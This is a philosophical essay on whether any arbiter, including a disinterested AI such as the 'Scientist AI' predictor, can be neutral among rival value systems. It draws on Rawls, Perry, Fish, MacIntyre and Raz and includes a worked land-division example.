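# Can Any Judge Be Neutral Among Rival Conceptions of the Good?

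## A judge with no stake still needs a standard

In political philosophy, neutrality is the ideal that an authority should not take sides between its subjects' rival views about how to live. Philosophers have mostly discussed it in relation to the state, but the question of neutrality arises for anyone who has to decide between people with different values. Some people now hope that an artificial intelligence with nothing to gain could decide such cases more fairly than a human can.

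Conceptions of the good are views of what makes a life, or a world, worth having. Hedonism, for example, holds that pleasant experience is the only thing good in itself. A believer who thinks the point of life is to obey a law revealed by God will give up a good deal of pleasure to obey it. *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) notes that some people think parts of the natural world would be valuable even if no human being existed. If people with these three views had to decide what to do with an empty valley, the hedonist would want a resort, the believer would want a settlement built around a place of worship, and the person who values nature for itself would want everyone to stay out.

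A value system is a conception of the good together with the moral rules and priorities that usually come with it. Two hedonists can agree that only pleasure matters but disagree about whether one may lie to produce it. An arbiter is whoever decides between value systems when they conflict, whether a state, a court, a person or an AI.

Much of this conflict is hard to see in everyday politics because people with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and autonomy are worth having. But these goods are useful for almost any purpose, as the research organisation Forethought points out in *Convergence and Compromise*. Agreement about them is therefore weak evidence that people agree on what they are for.

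### An arbiter with nothing to gain

An old worry about judges is that they may have a stake in the case. James Madison wrote in *The Federalist 10* (1787) that "no man is allowed to be a judge in his own cause," because interest would bias his judgment and might corrupt his integrity. He was thinking of legislators, who settle a dispute between creditors and debtors when they pass a law about private debts, and who are creditors and debtors themselves. Because wise statesmen will not always be in office to solve the problem, Madison argued for a republic so large and varied that no single interest could easily form a majority. Every available judge was human and had interests, so the only remedy was to set those interests against each other.

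An AI seems to offer a judge without interests, which Madison could not have. In 2025 the Albanian government said it had appointed an AI agent as minister for public procurement, as part of its anti-corruption reforms. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) takes this as a sign that the public sees people in power as carrying a "baggage" of relationships and interests that AIs lack. The paper adds that algorithmic bias makes this less true than many would expect.

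AI judging is further along in commercial disputes. In 2024, the American Arbitration Association introduced an "AI Arbitrator" that reads the submissions in documents-only construction cases and drafts awards for review (Gorer, 2026, *AI Arbitration*). Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including how to divide up the resources of space. But Bentham's Bulldog also favours political rights for AIs, and an AI with its own rights to protect would be another interested party.

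The purest form of a judge with no stake is an AI with no goals and no claim on resources. The closest thing to a worked-out design is "Scientist AI", which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes as generating hypotheses about the world and estimating probabilities, with no persistent goals that could drive its actions. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) develop its central component, a predictor they call disinterested because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Training is supposed to ensure this by having the system learn from a fixed body of data and never rewarding it based on what happens after someone uses a prediction, so nothing in training directly favours predictions that push events in a preferred direction.

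Bengio and colleagues want a system that makes forecasts and serves as a safety check on other AI systems. They do not offer this system as a judge between value systems, and their safety result depends on assumptions about training that a real system would have to meet. Even if it all worked and gave us an arbiter with nothing to gain or lose from any verdict, that arbiter would still need a standard for judging between value systems.

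### Stake and standard

A judge hears a dispute over a will. The dead man left his house to "my children", and he had raised a stepdaughter. If the judge is the stepdaughter's husband, he has a stake, meaning something he would gain or lose by the verdict, and he has to step down. His replacement has never met the family and will inherit nothing, but she still has to decide whether "children" has its statutory meaning or the meaning the dead man intended. Only one of those readings gives the stepdaughter a share of the house. In deciding between them, the judge is choosing a standard, the criterion by which an arbiter ranks, admits or rejects the claims before it. A judge can be partial through her standard as well as her stake, so removing the stake removes only one possible source of partiality.

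In most arbitration this hardly matters, because the parties bring a standard with them. The Master of the Rolls, a senior English judge, noted in *AI in Arbitration*, a June 2026 speech on the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's website, that parties can agree to let a machine make the final decision in their dispute, just as they can agree on the law that will apply. Two construction firms that have signed a contract and chosen a legal system have little to fear except a judge who is bribed, careless or incompetent. A hedonist and a follower of revealed law have agreed on no such standard. Madison's creditors and debtors are an intermediate case. He wrote that justice ought to hold the balance between them, which assumes that a standard of justice exists and that interest is what keeps people from applying it.

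The separation is unusually easy to see in Bengio and colleagues' design. Their predictor estimates how likely things are, and separate code applies explicit criteria to those estimates to determine what happens next. For instance, the code withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted risk of a specified harm too far above the risk of giving no answer. The definition of harm and the limit on acceptable risk come from outside the predictor.

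The training data record moral claims in a similar way. "Torture is wrong" appears as something a particular person said, since everyone can agree that the person said it, whatever they think about moral truth. Bengio and colleagues write that if moral claims do have a truth value, the system is not guaranteed to converge on it. An arbiter could ask such a machine how each group would react to a proposed division of the valley, or how long the peace would last, but somebody would still have to say what makes a division fair.

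Even the predictor's disinterest is defined relative to its prior, the probabilities it starts from before it has seen any data. Bengio and colleagues define disinterest partly by a test of symmetry. If possible futures share the same past and the prior treats them as equivalent, swapping them should not change the predictor's answers. In their words, this gives neutrality "only up to the evenness of the prior". They also acknowledge that somebody could engineer the prior or the data so that honest predictions steer events towards harm, which means that a person with a stake could still use a disinterested predictor to influence the outcome.

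Removing a judge's stake is still useful. Madison observed that people's opinions and their self-love influence each other, and a judge with something to gain will tend to be convinced by the standard that benefits them. A disinterested judge has no such reason to prefer one standard to another but must still use one, so whether the judge can be neutral depends on whether any standard can be neutral.

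### Where the ideal of neutrality came from

The search for a neutral standard grew out of religious conflict. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, liberal thinkers in the seventeenth century tried to limit the coercive power of church and government, arguing that people are fallible and that individuals know their own interests best. Kevin Vallier (2022), in Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality*, names Pierre Bayle, Roger Williams, Baruch Spinoza and John Locke among the prominent figures, but warns against giving them too much credit, because their views had little effect on institutions for a long time and toleration came mostly from political necessity. Neutrality extends the idea from religion to every dispute about how to live. If the state should not decide which church is true, perhaps it also should not decide whether a life of prayer is better than a life of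 surfing.

The modern philosophical version begins with John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. They do not know their intelligence or strength, and *Liberalism and Nihilism* (1985) quotes a passage in which Rawls says they do not know their conceptions of the good either. Someone who does not know whether she will be a believer or a hedonist cannot tilt the rules towards either. Rawls thought they would agree on two principles. The first gives each person the most extensive liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. The second requires that social and economic inequalities benefit the least advantaged and attach to positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity. The device removes the choosers' stakes and hides their values from them, so it looked like a route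 to a neutral standard, but critics soon argued that it favoured an individualistic view of life from the start.

Ronald Dworkin treated neutrality as the defining feature of liberalism. In *Liberalism* (1978), he argued that government should be neutral on what he called "the question of the good life". His reason was equality. Citizens disagree about what gives value to life, so he thought a government that prefers one answer fails to treat them all as equals.

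Two years later Bruce Ackerman tried to do without that prior commitment. In *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980), he imagines people who hold power having to justify it in conversation with anyone who challenges them. Under his rule, quoted in the London Review of Books, a reason is no good if it requires the power-holder to assert that his conception of the good is better than a fellow citizen's. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books objected that Ackerman was trying to build a whole theory of justice with neutrality as its only axiom. The reviewer held that neutrality cannot come before equality, unless it is defined so broadly that even liberals would have to reject it.

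By 2012, even liberal political philosophers were fast approaching a consensus against neutrality, according to Alan Patten's *Liberal Neutrality*. Rawls and Dworkin had both played down the idea in their later work, and Richard Arneson had published *Liberal neutrality on the good*, which he called an "autopsy" of it.

### Three things neutrality can mean

Part of the trouble was that people were using the word "neutrality" for several different demands. Neutrality of justification requires that the reasons for a decision not rest on a judgment that one conception of the good is better than another. Neutrality of effect requires that a decision help or hinder every conception of the good to the same degree. Patten, who defends a limited form of neutrality, added neutrality of treatment, which requires the authority to accommodate rival conceptions equally, regardless of how well each then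 does.

One of Patten's examples shows how a policy can be neutral in some of these senses but not others. A town that has always banned team sports on its field now lets any group book it for any game. Many residents want to play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a match. Suppose the town's reason is that people should have somewhere to exercise. That reason does not rank the two games, and both sets of players have the same right to book, so the policy is neutral in justification and in treatment. It is not neutral in effect, because softball has become much easier to play and cricket has not.

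If the town instead reserves the field for softball because softball brings in more fees, its reason still doesn't depend on ranking one way of life above another, but it no longer treats the two games equally. If it opens the field to everyone and also pays for a bus to bring cricketers from neighbouring towns, until cricket is as easy to play as softball, it evens out the effects by treating the games differently.

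Neutrality of effect also needs a baseline against which to measure help and hindrance. The open field does the cricketers no harm compared with the old ban, but it leaves them badly off compared with a town where both games flourish. "Success" is also ambiguous. Patten distinguishes how many people take up a way of life from how easy it is to pursue, and a policy can change one without the other.

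### Land and energy for three groups

In a made-up case, an arbiter has to divide 900 square kilometres of empty land among three groups, and whoever gets a piece of land also controls the energy it can yield. The arbiter wants none of the land or energy. The 6,000 hedonists want as much pleasant experience as possible, and can always use more land and energy to produce more of it. The observant, who number 2,000, want to live under revealed law. They need 200 square kilometres for their towns, farms and places of worship, and more land would add nothing to what they care about. The 1,000 preservationists want nature left untouched, ideally all of it. The other two groups will build on or farm whatever land they receive.

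All three groups agree that the division should be equal. The arbiter could give each group the same amount of land, give each person the same amount, or aim for equal satisfaction, where each group gets the same fraction of what it wants. For equal satisfaction, the arbiter measures the hedonists' and the preservationists' land against the full 900 square kilometres, and the observant's against their 200. If *s* is the common fraction, then 900*s* + 200*s* + 900*s* = 900, so *s* = 0.45. The table gives each group's land in square kilometres, with the share of its wants met in brackets.

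| What the arbiter equalises | Hedonists | Observant | Preservationists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land per group | 300 (33%) | 300 (100%) | 300 (33%) |
| Land per person | 600 (67%) | 200 (100%) | 100 (11%) |
| Satisfaction | 405 (45%) | 90 (45%) | 405 (45%) |

Each group gets its largest holding under a different rule. The hedonists do best when the arbiter counts people, the preservationists when it measures satisfaction, and the observant when every group gets the same. The arbiter gets nothing under any rule, so having no stake doesn't help it choose among the rules.

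The arbiter can't settle this choice by appealing to the three senses of neutrality either. Patten describes a philanthropist funding two worthy projects, who can give both the same sum (neutrality of treatment) or whatever sums would bring them closest to equal success (neutrality of effect). Here, though, even equal treatment is ambiguous, because the arbiter can treat either groups or persons equally, and switching from groups to persons doubles the hedonists' holding. The preservationists might add that a count of people leaves out the forest, which they are there to speak for.

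Using satisfaction as the standard also has problems. The observant get less than half of what they need because they asked for little, while two groups with unlimited wants get 405 square kilometres each. The result also depends on how satisfaction is scaled. If the arbiter decided that 600 square kilometres should be enough for the hedonists and scored them against that figure, everyone's score would rise to about 53 per cent and the hedonists' land would fall from 405 to about 318 square kilometres.

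Philosophers who want the state to be neutral have run into the same problem when they ask what a fair share is. In *Liberalism and Capabilities*, Lehning (1990) doubted that Rawls had adequately described the conditions under which each citizen could fulfil his own conception of the good, and found Dworkin's answer problematic too. Lehning turned to the economist Amartya Sen, who measures people's shares by their capabilities, meaning what they are actually able to do and to be.

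## The argument that every standard takes a side

If somebody asks the arbiter why it counted people and not groups, it has to give a reason, and that reason will rest on a further standard that others can question. Greek sceptics built a philosophy on this difficulty. The main surviving source is Sextus Empiricus's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, probably from the second or third century CE. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) calls it the best and fullest account of the school. Pyrrhonian sceptics trained themselves to find an equally strong argument against any argument they met. When neither side outweighed the other, they suspended judgement, and they found that peace of mind followed.

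### The problem of the criterion

Honey tastes sweet to a healthy person and bitter to someone with jaundice. They can't settle what honey is really like by tasting it again, because their sense of taste is what differs. Sextus thought people who disagree about what to pursue in life are in the same position. A Platonist will tell you to agree with Plato, and an Epicurean with Epicurus. In the translation in *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, a philosopher who offers to decide a question that divides philosophers "is himself to be judged, but is not a judge". Sextus also rejected going by the majority, since nobody could visit every nation and find out what most people think.

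The obvious remedy is a judge from outside the dispute. Sextus replied that such a judge would have to be in no condition at all, neither healthy nor ill, neither moving nor still, and of no particular age, which he thought absurd. It is less absurd now, because a machine is never hungry, drunk or in love, and those were the sorts of condition he had in mind.

But Sextus had another argument that applies whatever condition the judge is in. If someone prefers one view to another without a criterion, we have no reason to trust the preference. If they have a criterion, we can ask for proof that it is sound, and then we need a criterion for judging the proof. The judge can keep giving new criteria forever, argue in a circle, or stop and assume something. Sextus objected to the last option that if one person may assume something without proof, an opponent has just as much right to assume the opposite.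 Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, and even a judge with no stake in the dispute faces it.

### Perry, Fish, Smith and MacIntyre

Four writers of the 1980s and 1990s used this old difficulty to argue against neutrality in politics. Michael Perry's *Neutral Politics?* (1989) asks whether citizens may rely on their religious beliefs when they make political choices. Liberals who wanted a neutral politics had answered that political choices must have a neutral justification. In his central passage, which Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010) quotes at length, Perry argues that any government choice people really contest is good for the community on some conceptions of the human good and bad on others. Whoever justifies the choice therefore has to side with one of those conceptions. The decision to be neutral is itself such a choice, because theocrats and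 Stalinists reject it. Perry concludes: "There is no neutral justification for neutral political justification."

Perry notes that Bruce Ackerman, whose rules for political conversation were one of the main attempts at neutrality, had conceded that nobody can justify neutrality in a way that is neutral among all conceptions of the good, since some of them condemn neutrality. In *Politics Without Brackets on Religious Convictions*, Gaffney traces Perry's argument to the premise that basic moral beliefs belong less to individuals than to communities, for which Perry drew on the theologian Stanley Hauerwas. Hauerwas thought that people can justify moral principles only from within a tradition, not from the point of view of just anyone.

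Stanley Fish, a literary theorist who also writes about law, disputes the idea that opponents can at least share the rules of reasoning. *Stanley Fish replies to Richard John Neuhaus* grants that believers and unbelievers both reason, and may even reason in the same way, but argues that they start from first premises the other side denies. Fish's example is the war in heaven in Milton's *Paradise Lost*. The rebel angels feel pain for the first time and take it as proof of how bravely they are resisting a tyrant. The loyal angels discover that God has sent them into a battle he has arranged for them not to win, and find a way to rejoice in it. Both sides consider the evidence but disagree about what it is evidence of, and no rule of evidence can settle which premise they should start from.

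*Nobody's neutral* (Griffiths, 2000) describes the principles Fish attacks as general standards, such as fairness, that a radical feminist and a conservative Southern Baptist are both supposed to be able to accept. Fish took this attack furthest in *Mission Impossible* (1997), an article on church and state. It claims that any way of talking, including talk of fairness and impartiality, shuts some people out and so coerces them (quoted in Swanson, 1999, *Letter to Stanley Fish*). Some people infer from this that only power is left, which would need a further argument.

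In *Foreordained Failure* (1995), the law professor Steven D. Smith made a more specific case about the search for a principle of religious freedom in the US Constitution. A theory of religious freedom is supposed to mediate between religious and secular citizens. But to say what religious freedom is for and how far it goes, the theorist needs background beliefs about God, human nature and the purpose of government, and the citizens disagree about those beliefs. Law & Liberty's *The Illusion of Religious Neutrality* argues that judges find the ideal of neutrality almost irresistible, even though it is impossible, because religious freedom seems to require equality and equality seems to require neutrality. The essay adds that trying to achieve neutrality undermines the constitutional commitment to religious freedom.

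Alasdair MacIntyre's *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) compares several traditions of thought about justice, including those of Aristotle and Augustine, and treats liberalism as another such tradition. In a passage that Perry quotes, MacIntyre says that the traditions share some standards, but not enough to settle their disagreements. Their adherents all give logic some authority, for example, and without that they could not disagree in the way they do.

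### The argument in steps

These writers differ in their targets and their conclusions, but it is possible to put what they have in common into one argument:

1. To reach a verdict between two value systems, an arbiter needs a standard.
2. If a standard has enough content to decide the case, some value systems accept it and others reject it.
3. An arbiter who applies the standard treats those who reject it as mistaken.
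4. So every verdict between value systems takes a side.
5. Nothing here depends on what the arbiter stands to gain or lose, so removing its stake changes nothing.

Even tossing a coin, one way to resist the opening premise, relies on a standard. The coin doesn't rank pleasure above prayer, but somebody must first decide that the two plans for the land deserve equal chances, and that a group of 1,000 should get the same chance as a group of 6,000.

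A better reply comes from Roderick Chisholm, the philosopher who did most to revive the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* describes his view, particularism, on which people should start from particular things they know and work out their criteria afterwards. An arbiter could begin with cases it is sure of, for instance that the hedonists may not drive the observant off their farms by force, and then look for a standard that fits those cases. It could therefore reach some verdicts before it had a standard. This wouldn't help much if the three groups disagreed about which cases are clear, as they probably would. The premise needs amending to say that a verdict needs either a standard or some settled cases, and people can dispute the cases too.

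### Are thin standards partisan?

The claim that any decisive standard has opponents is easier to believe about pleasure or revealed law than about consistency, factual accuracy or the avoidance of suffering.

Almost everybody accepts consistency as a standard, but it usually doesn't settle anything, because a hedonist, a believer and a defender of wild nature can all be consistent. If the arbiter marks value systems down for their contradictions, the standard favours hedonism for a reason that has little to do with whether pleasure is the only good. The observant have inherited scripture, custom and centuries of rulings, with plenty of room for conflict between them, while a hedonist with one principle has much less to contradict. Perry also quotes MacIntyre's remark that incoherence is always a reason to inquire further, but is not a conclusive reason to give up a belief until something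 less incoherent turns up. An arbiter who disqualified the observant for a contradiction would be applying a harsher rule than that.

Factual accuracy is similar. All three groups want to know how much rain falls on the land, and nobody objects to the arbiter doing its arithmetic correctly. Fish describes truths such as "two plus two equals four" as "below ideology", accepted by everyone because nobody has an interest in disputing them. Accuracy becomes contentious when it would decide between value systems. The observant believe that a revelation took place, which is a claim about history, while the claim that only pleasure is good makes no checkable prediction by itself. A test of factual accuracy can therefore count against the observant but hardly against the hedonists. The two sides will also disagree about how to run the test. In Fish's example, an unbeliever reasons that no man can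 rise from the dead, so Jesus did not. A believer reasons that since no man could do it, whoever did it is more than a man.

Avoiding suffering is a standard with more content and more opponents. Few people would mind if the arbiter used it to choose between plans that were otherwise equally good. As the main standard, it amounts to half of the hedonists' creed. Animals in an untouched forest starve and eat each other, so a strict rule of minimising suffering might favour clearing the forest, which the preservationists would regard as a catastrophe. Religiously observant people may value a fast partly because it is hard. Kent Greenawalt's proposal that laws should have a secular purpose includes a related rule. As Perry reads it, the belief that an act is wrong even though it harms nobody is not a good enough reason to restrict people's liberty. Under that rule, people who think some harmless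 acts are gravely wrong lose before the debate begins.

Perry argues that relying even on premises that nearly everyone shares is not neutral, because it privileges the beliefs that the prevailing conceptions of the good have in common over the beliefs that distinguish them. He also doubts that people agree on these premises as much as they seem to. They may all agree to distribute resources according to "worth" while one of them means worth in the eyes of God and another means worth according to the laws of nature.

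So standards tend to gain opponents as they gain content, but how much this matters in a given dispute depends on whether those opponents are parties to it.

### Neutral between whom?

Suppose two schools of observant believers disagree about whether farmers may open the irrigation channels on the day of rest. Both accept the same scripture and early commentators, so an arbiter who knows the texts well can decide the question by a standard they already share. A hedonist would think the whole dispute was nonsense, but the ruling doesn't bind the hedonist. The arbiter's standard is neutral between the two schools even though it takes a side against hedonism.

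For every standard, there may well be a value system that rejects it, but two particular value systems might still both accept a standard that could decide between them. The impossibility argument skips too quickly over this possibility. Perry states the limit himself in a note, where he says that government cannot be neutral among all possible competing positions. His example is the competing positions on whether to be neutral between two others, which leaves open whether government can be neutral between those two.

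Much of what people ordinarily call neutrality is of this local kind. Sofianopoulos (1995), in *Three Views of Political Philosophizing and the Idea of State Neutrality*, notes that a football referee stays neutral even when a penalty decides the match, because the referee applies rules that already have authority in the game. He also considers a harder case from the Yugoslav wars of the time, in which a country declares itself neutral but sends troops to protect civilians and so sometimes obstructs one army more than the other. One possible defence is that the leaders on both sides say they deplore attacks on civilians, so the peacekeepers are holding them to a value they profess. This is weaker than the referee's case, since a leader may not believe what he says in public.

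Neutrality between two people can become impossible when a third arrives. Iwasa gives an arithmetical example in which people want different amounts of a single good. If one person wants −4 and another wants 6, the state can supply 1, which is 5 away from each. If a third person wants 1, supplying 1 gives the newcomer exactly what they want and still leaves the others 5 away. No number is equally far from all three. Iwasa adds that the state could come close to neutrality by supplying an absurd amount that nobody wants, such as 1,000. But the distances would be nearly equal only in proportion. The three people would be 1,004, 994 and 999 away from what they want, so the gap between the best and worst treated would be 10, compared with 5 when the state supplied 1.

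The example also depends on there being only one good. On a map, three towns that don't lie on a straight line always have a point equally far from all of them, but adding a fourth town usually means there is no such point. Iwasa may be right that real societies contain far too many people for such a point to exist, but an arbiter between two or three parties is more likely to find one than a state is.

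### Treating the loser as mistaken

An arbiter can apply a standard without believing in it. English judges sometimes decide cases under foreign law without thinking it is better than their own, and when they rule against someone, they are not judging how he lives. In this sense, the third step of the argument is false as it stands.

Perry's version of the argument withstands this objection because it concerns how a standard is justified. The loser can ask why this standard should bind someone who rejects it. The arbiter might answer that the two sides will fight unless someone decides. A person who ranks honour above survival will not accept that reason, so Perry would say the arbiter has sided with one conception of the human good against another.

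This argument depends heavily on what counts as a conception of the good. Perry includes views about what it is good for a political community to do, and Iwasa explicitly treats a conception of politics as a conception of the good. If the term is that wide, any reason for a political decision expresses a conception of the good, and neutrality is impossible almost by definition. If the term means only a view of what makes a life or a world worth having, then giving "this will stop the fighting" as a reason doesn't rank pleasure above prayer, even though some people will reject that reason. Perry's argument is still strong when applied to value systems that include a view of politics. A theocrat believes that living under a religious government is part of living well, and a decision to keep government secular implies that he is wrong about that. A hedonist who would accept any constitution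 that let him keep enjoying himself has much less reason to object.

### Does the argument prove too much?

Sextus's circle applies to facts as well as values, as he intended. Sankey (2011), in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion*, finds the same reasoning throughout modern philosophy of science. Thomas Kuhn wrote that when scientists debate which paradigm (roughly, a framework of theory and method) to adopt, each group uses its own paradigm to defend that paradigm. Paul Feyerabend complained to Imre Lakatos that Lakatos could explain how research programmes change rationally given some standards, but had never explained how the standards themselves do. Barry Barnes and David Bloor applied the point to logic, since anyone who tries to justify deduction has to use it.

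If this kind of circularity makes an arbiter partisan, then an astronomer who rules against astrology is partisan too. Most people who find the argument attractive when it is applied to values would not accept that conclusion, though Sextus would have accepted it.

Sankey's own solution combines Chisholm's particularism with a test of reliability. People start from particular facts they already know and check which methods get them right. Chisholm admitted that this begs the question against the sceptic, but he thought scepticism was no better justified as a starting point. The method works well enough for weather forecasts, because rival forecasters can all observe the weather. It is harder to apply to values, because the test needs cases that both sides accept. Some exist, since hardly anyone defends torture for amusement, but hedonists and believers tend to disagree about the very cases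 that an arbiter would need.

The circularity shows only that nobody can prove a standard from nothing. This is true of every standard, so it gives no side a special grievance. To show that a standard is partisan, one must also show that the parties have no test they both accept. That is often true, but someone has to check it in each dispute.

### Is the argument itself neutral?

Chisholm thought every response to the problem of the criterion begs the question, including the sceptic's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that the sceptic assumes we cannot know any particular truth until we have a criterion, and cannot have a criterion until we know some truths. Someone who already claims to know a few things can deny that assumption.

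Sextus Empiricus anticipates this problem and compares the sceptic's formulas to purgative drugs, which expel themselves from the body along with everything else. He says he only reports how things appear to him and asserts nothing about how they really are. This may keep the sceptic consistent, but it would not make him a neutral arbiter. Sextus knows that nobody can stay wholly inactive, so he advises living by appearances, which include the laws and customs of one's country. He mentions that by custom people regard piety as good. An arbiter who followed this advice in a pious country would suspend judgement about religion but still enforce the pious custom.

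The modern versions also have beneficiaries. If secular reasons are no more neutral than religious ones, the case for keeping religion out of public argument is weaker, and Perry later defended a larger place for religion in politics. That doesn't make his argument unsound. A more awkward problem is that he and Fish both expect readers of every persuasion to follow their reasoning to a controversial conclusion. If readers can settle the dispute about neutrality with shared logic and some observations about how people disagree, then thin standards sometimes decide more than these writers allow. If they can't, a liberal reader has no more reason to accept this conclusion than a believer has to accept a secular one.

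### MacIntyre's way out

MacIntyre agreed that there is no neutral ground between traditions, but he argued that one tradition can still rationally defeat another. The process begins when a tradition's members run into a problem that they recognise as serious and their own methods stop making progress on it. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis. Sometimes they resolve it by inventing new ideas. If they can't, a rival tradition may be able to solve the problem and explain why they were bound to get stuck on it. If they can see this, they have a reason to prefer the rival by their own standards, without appealing to a standard above both traditions.

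MacIntyre takes one of his examples from physics. Late medieval theorists of motion could describe certain difficulties in their theory but not resolve them. Galileo and his successors resolved them and could explain why the older theory had run into them. MacIntyre thought one moral tradition can defeat another in the same way, though people can recognise this only if they have learned the rival tradition almost as a second first language.

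Fish says that evidence from outside a faith won't shake it, but he allows that a believer may be unable to reconcile the Holocaust with a merciful God and end up in a crisis of faith. The faith then fails by the believer's own standards, and MacIntyre adds that a rival might have a better answer. MacIntyre's account does not apply to people like Milton's rebel angels, who can treat any setback as further proof that they are right.

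On MacIntyre's account, an arbiter has little to do. It can't declare a tradition defeated, because the defeat consists in the tradition's own members coming to see it. MacIntyre also thought that a person outside every tradition lacks the resources even to ask which one is best. If so, an arbiter with no values of its own would be unusually badly placed to say which of three value systems had won.

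### The three groups again

Suppose only the hedonists and the observant have a claim on the 900 square kilometres. The observant have no use for more than 200, so they lose nothing by giving up any surplus. The table shows each group's land in square kilometres under the three rules for equal shares.

| What the arbiter equalises | Hedonists | Observant | After the observant give up their surplus |
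|---|---|---|---|
| Land per group | 450 | 450 | 700 and 200 |
| Land per person | 675 | 225 | 700 and 200 |
| Satisfaction | 736 | 164 | 736 and 164 |

Counting groups and counting people now give the same answer, so the arbiter can leave open which to use without loss to either side. Equal satisfaction still gives a different answer, so the arbiter still has to choose whether to use that standard instead.

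The question of whether to count groups or people comes up again when the preservationists arrive. If each group gets 300 square kilometres, the observant have 100 to spare, which both the hedonists and the preservationists want. The arbiter could split it evenly between them, or six to one in the hedonists' favour, in proportion to their numbers. If the arbiter counts people from the start, there is no surplus, and the preservationists get 100 square kilometres in total.

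The arbiter doesn't have to take a side between the hedonists and the observant about how to live. "Everyone counts equally" is a view about who has a claim, and someone can hold it while thinking that pleasure is the only good or that obedience to God is. The preservationists have a stronger complaint. They think the forest matters in itself, and any rule that shares out land among claimants treats the forest as something for people to divide. Giving them a bigger share doesn't answer this complaint, because they object to dividing the forest at all. The arbiter's standard therefore contradicts their conception of the good, as the impossibility argument predicts.

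The arbiter might wait, hoping that one tradition will eventually defeat the others on MacIntyre's terms. That could take centuries, and nobody would build on the land in the meantime, so the preservationists would get what they wanted for as long as the argument went on.

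## The argument that every outcome takes a side

Waiting would favour the preservationists even if the arbiter had no opinion about forests. Perry and Fish attacked neutrality by asking what reasons an arbiter could give. Other philosophers ask instead how the decision affects each side. If a neutral decision has to help or hinder every side equally, then perhaps no decision is neutral, including a decision to do nothing.

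The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave this problem its best-known treatment in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He thought governments may promote good ways of life, but he defined neutrality more carefully than most of its defenders.

### Helping and hindering to an equal degree

On Raz's definition, which Iwasa quotes, a person is neutral only if they can affect the parties' fortunes, they help or hinder the parties equally, and they do so because the effect is equal. Raz calls this principled neutrality. Someone who affects both sides equally for some other reason has only by-product neutrality. For example, a shopkeeper who sells the same map to two rival expeditions because both can pay has by-product neutrality if the map is equally useful to both.

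The AI predictor that Bengio and colleagues call disinterested isn't supposed to aim at any effect, so it would be neutral in its effects only by coincidence. A forecast that two sides can both read will often help the richer side more, because that side can afford to act on it. In an interview, Raz made a related point about Rawls, whose idea of neutrality means ignoring information about how political decisions affect people's chances of a good life. Raz thought this ignorance was unlikely to produce equal effects.

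Alan Montefiore, who edited the collection *Neutrality and Impartiality* (1975), had also insisted that a neutral party must be able to influence the conflict. Sofianopoulos gives the example of Ireland when Peru and Ecuador fought in 1995. Ireland had few or no links with either country, so it was detached from the conflict rather than neutral in it.

The arbiter's task also depends on which fortunes it is supposed to keep equal. Raz separates a person's chance of living by the ideal they already hold from the chance that they will adopt one ideal rather than another. Suppose the observant receive all 200 square kilometres they need, and the hedonists build a resort along the boundary. The observant can still live by revealed law, but some of their children will see the resort and leave. The arbiter can ignore this if it only has to protect people's chances of living by the ideals they have.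 But if it also has to keep each ideal equally likely to win followers, it must interfere with the resort, which would hinder the hedonists.

Raz took neutralists to want both, because their writings gave no reason to stop at the easier version. Wojciech Sadurski, a legal scholar who defended neutrality against him in 1990, thought the harder version was impossible and that liberals did not need it. Rawls, who designed the most famous neutral starting point, also gave up on equal effects. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) reports that he thought institutions such as schools inevitably influence which outlooks do well, and that trying to counteract this is futile. He kept neutrality of aim, which forbids the state to do anything intended to favour one outlook over another.

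### Two children and their father

In an example Raz takes from Montefiore, two children each ask their father to support them in a quarrel. The father knows that if he stays out of it, the older child, who is stronger and more resourceful, will win. If he helps or hinders both equally, the older child still wins. If their strengths are 10 and 6, for instance, adding 3 to each makes them 13 and 9. Montefiore remarks that to the weaker child this may look like a very odd form of neutrality.

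Measuring the father's support by its effect on each child's chances doesn't help. Only one child can win, so he can't raise both children's chances. If the older child has a nine in ten chance of winning before he does anything, he can help both equally only by leaving the odds as they are.

Raz concluded that neutrality and fairness are different, and that in some situations there is no reason to be neutral. But the example doesn't show that neutrality is impossible, because the father can easily be neutral. The objection is that he shouldn't be. Sofianopoulos thinks the case seems odd only because of what we expect from parents. People rarely say that a neutral country should help the weaker side in a war, although some argued in the 1990s that the United Nations should make the two sides in Yugoslavia more equal.

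Professional mediators regularly face the father's problem. Bogdanoski (2012), in *The 'Neutral' Mediator's Perennial Dilemma*, argues that a mediator who intervenes in an imbalance of power does not automatically stop being neutral, because what neutrality requires depends on the parties and the circumstances. For example, a wife who has never seen the household accounts can hardly negotiate a divorce settlement until someone makes her husband produce them. This is sensible advice, but to follow it a mediator has to judge how much help is enough, which requires some view of what makes a negotiation fair.

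### Uruguay and the baseline

Raz's example of Uruguay comes closer to showing that neutrality is impossible. Uruguay had no relations with Somalia or Ethiopia when they were at war. Suppose it could have supplied them with a commodity that was useful to both but scarce in only one. If failing to help a country counts as hindering it, Uruguay was hindering the country with the shortage and could become neutral only by supplying that country. But on the ordinary understanding, a country that starts sending militarily useful goods to one side during a war gives up its neutrality. So neutrality requires or forbids the shipment depending on whether we compare Uruguay's conduct with what it could have done or with what it had been doing.

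Iwasa reads Raz as holding that there are always rival baselines like these, that they lead to conflicting verdicts, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one. If this is right, nobody can say which action is neutral.

Sadurski replies that Uruguay could stay neutral by carrying on as before. Countries go to war with rational expectations about their resources, including who will supply them. A country that never expected supplies from Uruguay loses nothing if Uruguay sends none. Iwasa answers that rational expectations can differ even in the same circumstances, because people start from different assumptions.

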